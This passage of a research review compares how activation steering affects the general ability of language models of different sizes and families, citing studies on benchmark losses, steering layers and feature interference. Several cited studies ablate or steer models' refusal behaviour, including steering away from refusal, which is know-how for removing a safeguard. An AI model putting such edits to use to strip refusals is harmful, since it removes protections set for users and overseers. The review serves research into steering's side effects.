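Larger models lost less general performance at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, and the three families behaved much alike. Braun and colleagues suggest that a large model's extra layers help it absorb the edit. They also found that steering changed the target behaviour more in larger models. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the same coefficient amounts to a weaker edit in a large model because its activations may be longer.

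Adding a matching prompt can reduce the steering strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting average sentiment by roughly half a point on a scale from −1 to 1 took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only about 0.5 with the prompt added. At equal strength, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so the benefit comes from using a lower strength.

### Does size help when the effect is the same?

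Braun and colleagues compared models at the same coefficient, but comparing them at a similar change in behaviour gives a different impression. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered towards hundreds of general concepts, not refusal or emotion, and combined eleven side effects on language, ability and safety into one score.

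One of the strongest methods, a learned vector whose strength varies by token, raised the target concept's score by 1.20 points out of 2 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model. The combined side effects were about the same in both, at 0.11 and 0.12.

The researchers edited layer 20 in both models, which weakens this comparison. That layer is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the 9B model. Editing a better layer might have given the 9B model a clearer advantage.

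At both sizes, side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. No activation method beat a good prompt at getting the concept into the text without also causing more side effects. The trade-off was also worse outside English. With a plain difference-in-means vector on the 2B model, the relevance of answers, scored out of 2, fell by 0.27 in English and by an average of 0.61 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

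*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) varies the model family while holding size nearly constant. It steers seven behaviours, including refusal, up and down by addition in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj picked the setting that changed the behaviour most while keeping the likely loss on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag within a fixed limit, then tested that setting unchanged on new questions.

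With a budget of 3 percentage points, 55 combinations had a usable setting, and 40 of these passed the new tests of both behaviour and ability. The share that passed ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Limiting the loss to 1 point was much harder. Only 24 combinations had a setting that seemed to meet this limit, and just nine passed again on new questions. Some of the failures may reflect sampling error, since a test of about 1,500 questions can't reliably confirm a loss that small.

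The best layers differed more clearly between families. They were about 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen. Researchers who steer every model at the same relative depth could therefore mistake a poor choice of layer for a weakness of the family.

Raj's most important result is that GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10.2 points at the 3-point budget, which allowed much smaller losses on the multiple-choice tests. GSM8K played no part in choosing the settings. Raj used only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 drops were clear on their own, but the average drop is hard to dismiss.

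Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish free-form answers within 4,096 tokens, a fault that multiple-choice tests could not have revealed. At least one answer was unfinished at that point in 12 of 288 comparisons. All 12 involved Llama 3.1, and seven occurred when Raj steered it away from refusal.

Steering can thus look safe or harmful depending on the test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5%, and concludes that steering preserves general ability. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which studies models with weights stored at lower precision, describes MMLU as "dose-blind" and uses GSM8K as its main test of ability, a choice that Raj's results support.

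### Larger models, reasoning and agents

Steering can still greatly reduce the ability of a model with 70 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion. One method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score at every strength. Another did little harm when steering towards compassion, but lowered the score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. The third lowered scores on all the ability tests and collapsed at high strengths.

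The 16-point loss occurred because the method steers tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, and in this model ordinary tokens fall there too. The method therefore edited text unrelated to honesty, a problem that a larger model size doesn't prevent.

Most of the evidence on models that reason at length or act as agents comes from single models. García-Ferrero and colleagues found losses in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found losses in a 27-billion-parameter one, but these results don't show how the damage changes with size. Vu and Nguyen, Dang and Ngo, and Raj tested no model above 14 billion parameters and ran no agent tasks.

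The next table puts the main comparisons side by side. Changes are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Models and sizes | Edit | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models, 1.8–72B | Ablation of refusal | Standard benchmarks | Little, except on TruthfulQA |
| Vu and Nguyen | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2; 3–14B | Adaptive rotation, refusal | Six 100-question tests | Little in five models; Qwen2.5-3B fell at 160°–280° |
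| Dang and Ngo | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2; 1–9B | Rotation without the rule, refusal | Average of five 100-question tests | −11 to −77 |
| Dang and Ngo | Same models | Adaptive rotation, refusal | Same tests | +1 to −38 |
| Siu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Five methods; harmfulness, hallucination, bias | GPQA and ARC | Entanglement under 2% |
| Braun and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3; 0.6–70B | Addition, sentiment | Quality of summaries | Clear loss beyond strength 2; less in larger models |
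| Raj | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5; 7–8B | Addition, seven behaviours | GSM8K | −10.2 on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2; 2B and 9B | Learned vector, general concepts | Eleven side effects combined | Side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12 |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama 3.3 70B | Two of three methods, honesty | MMLU | About −3 at most; −16 |

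### Size, family, method or strength?

The method and strength of steering explain the losses better than model size or family does, because the losses differ greatly even within a single model. On Gemma-2-9B, Dang and Ngo's average was either 77% or zero, depending on whether the rotation used the adaptive rule. Llama-3.3-70B lost about 3 points on MMLU with one method and 16 with another.

Steering strength affects general performance in every model family tested. Raj found a correlation of 0.82 between the size of each edit, measured as a fraction of the activation's length, and how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Braun and colleagues found that quality fell in all 13 models once steering was strong enough.

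Larger models seem to tolerate a given edit better. In Dang and Ngo's test of rotation without the rule, the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters kept 22%, 44% and 74% of their unsteered averages. The summarisation results suggest the same. But Yang and colleagues found no clear benefit from size when the change in behaviour was similar, so a larger model may simply allow more steering before it breaks.

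The effect of model family is the hardest to isolate. Gemma did badly in Dang and Ngo's comparison, but Braun and colleagues found that newer Gemma models behaved much like Llama and Qwen. Differences in the best steering layer, the length of activations and the position of normalisation steps could all be mistaken for an effect of family. A fair test would tune the layer and strength for each model, then compare general ability at the same change in refusal or emotion.

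### Do small models pack features more tightly?

Vu and Nguyen attribute the trouble in small models to feature interference. Language models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Steering along one direction therefore also changes features whose directions overlap with it. Vu and Nguyen argue that small models have less room for features, so the steering plane is more likely to contain a competing one.

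The geometry supports a modest version of this idea. In a space of n dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about:

typical overlap = 1/√n

Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers per activation, which gives 0.022, and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, which gives 0.017. The same edit would therefore disturb an unrelated feature only about 1.3 times as much in the smaller model. Many small disturbances can add up, but this difference alone would suggest a gradual loss, not a collapse. A small model may also represent fewer features, so they may not be packed more tightly.

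Some of the evidence fits interference. Qwen2.5-3B's scores fell on every test on one side of the circle, as they would if the edit interfered with another feature in that direction. Changing the plane also had a large effect, which shows that the result depends on what the edit overlaps with.

The link with size is much weaker. In Dang and Ngo's tests with the adaptive rule, Llama-3.2-1B lost 2 points on average and Qwen2.5-3B lost nearly 9, though both have 2,048 numbers per activation. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 1,536 and lost less than 2 points. Without the rule, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63% and Gemma-2-9B scored zero, although their activations are the same size.

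Qwen2.5-3B may also be fragile for another reason. It was the only model affected by steering in Vu and Nguyen's random plane, which changed its behaviour erratically and often made its text incoherent. A random plane is unlikely to contain the same rival feature, so this model seems sensitive to edits in general.

Dang and Ngo attribute much of the loss in general performance to steering every layer. Their method, which steers only selected layers, kept Gemma-2-2B's GSM8K score at 69%, compared with 8% for adaptive rotation. The model's features were just as tightly packed in both cases, so packing can't be the only cause. But the two methods also use different rotation formulas, so the result doesn't prove that the choice of layers caused the difference.

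Researchers could test interference directly in Qwen2.5-3B. They could use a sparse autoencoder to find which features change most between 160° and 280°, remove those features' directions from the steering plane, and repeat the benchmarks. If the scores recovered while refusal still changed as much as before, a competing feature would be the likely cause of the drop. To test the claim about size, they would need models trained on the same data but with activations of different widths, each steered just enough to change refusal by the same amount.
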